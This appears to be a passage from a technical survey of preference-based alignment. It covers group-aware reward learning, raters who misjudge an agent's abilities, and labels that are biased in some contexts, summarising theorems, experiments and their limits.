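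Developers can also model types of rater. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes reward models that combine factors shared by all users with coefficients for each user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes models in which some raters choose more consistently than others, and examines when sparse, conflicting comparisons are enough to determine such models. In the coin-flip example, one comparison per anonymous user is not enough.

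Knowing which group a user belongs to can replace extra comparisons. If an account setting identified the minority in that example, members of that minority would choose A in 99% of comparisons, and a policy could give each group what it wants. The average utility would be 0.27, more than any single response achieves.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method for this that works even when groups overlap. The method learns one policy that depends on a user's group memberships, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. If a group's members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership carries no information about preferences, the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues still holds at every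 sample size.

The test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The learner received one simulated comparison for each person in the training set, and the ratings of people outside that set served as true utilities. The method's average distortion for the worst-off of six groups was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random. Nash learning raised average utility across the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

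Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, which may have favoured their method. Their experimental result is also stronger than what the theorem guarantees. With about 3,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem still allows a rival policy to beat the learned one by a margin of 0.84 over the whole population, when the largest possible margin is 1.

### Raters who misjudge the agent

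Raters who agree on the goal can still mislead the learner if they are wrong about its abilities. Suppose a shortcut along a cliff is worth 1 if a car stays on the road and $-1$ if it falls, while a detour is worth 0. A car that falls 70% of the time gets an average reward of $-0.4$ on the shortcut. Raters who believe the car never falls will label the shortcut as better, and training on more of their labels will still teach the car to take it.

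Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build this into the preference model. Their raters compare actions by how well the agent would do afterwards if it behaved as they expect. If a rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, the learned policy loses at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the policy that ideal beliefs would have produced. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so with $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the limit is 10. The theorem assumes noiseless labels and a separate choice of action for every state. For several misjudgements, the paper uses the largest $\delta$ in the same formula, but the limit should be twice as large, because a rater can overrate a bad action and underrate a good one in the same state.

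Whether the error is permanent depends on the agent. Dandekar and colleagues point out that if labels are unlimited and noiseless and the agent can behave perfectly, raters should assume that it will, because training will make the assumption true. The error persists if something other than data limits the agent, such as a small network or unreliable motors.

They simulated this with an agent that crosses a grid past two cliffs and takes a random action some of the time. These are its average returns after training on simulated preferences:

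| Share of random actions | Raters know the share | Raters assume no random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 30% | −3.7 | −4.1 |
| 50% | −7.4 | −8.5 |

Overconfident raters made the two agents with the most random actions somewhat worse, but they produced the better policy for the agent with 10% random actions, contrary to the theory. Overly cautious raters did more damage. When they assumed that the agent with no random actions took some, it earned between 1.7 and 3.5.

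A human study tested whether beliefs affect labels. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it crash, and a control group saw no video. All then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving ($p=0.015$), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covers 46 people per group, after attention checks removed 113 of the 259 participants, and uses only answers given with extremely high confidence. The study shows that a video can change labels, but not that the change would produce a worse driving policy.

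As a remedy, Dandekar and colleagues propose showing raters how the current policy actually behaves and updating these demonstrations as training proceeds. The examples must be representative, because a selection that hides failures would bias the labels.

### Labels that are wrong in some contexts

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies labels that are biased in a share $\alpha$ of contexts. Suppose 5% of prompts are medical, and raters choose the more confident of two answers 60% of the time. The confident answer is better in one possible world and worse in the other.

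The paper gives a lower bound on the loss of

$$\frac{G}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa},\qquad\kappa=4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon),$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $G$ is the average loss from choosing wrongly in all the biased contexts, and $\varepsilon$ is the distance of the choice probability from one half, here 0.1. This is not a permanent floor. After 1,000 labels the exponential factor is already below 2%.

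The set-up implies a stronger result than this formula. The second of the paper's two worlds reverses both the better answer and the direction of the raters' bias. The two reversals cancel, so raters choose the confident answer 60% of the time in both worlds and the labels are identical. No learner can guarantee a loss below $G/2$, however many labels it collects. If a wrong choice loses 1 point, $G$ is 0.05 and this lower bound is 0.025 points per prompt. A learner that trusts the raters loses the full 0.05 in the world where they are wrong. The paper describes simulations but reports no results from them.

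Gaikwad proposes a detector that flags the biased contexts so that developers can collect labels there. If those labels are right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 116 flagged prompts reduces the expected loss to a tenth of $G$. Without the detector, developers would have to label about 2,300 prompts to include 116 medical ones. But if the raters may be wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote does not correct their mistake.

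The flagged prompts therefore need better judges, not just more labels. If experts are right 90% of the time, eight of their labels achieve the same reduction, provided the bias has the same direction in all flagged contexts. Finding those contexts also takes outside information. One of the detectors Gaikwad suggests looks for prompts on which two separately trained reward models disagree, but models trained on labels from the same biased raters will tend to agree. Checking a random sample of ordinary labels against expert judgements can reveal a bias that the raters share.
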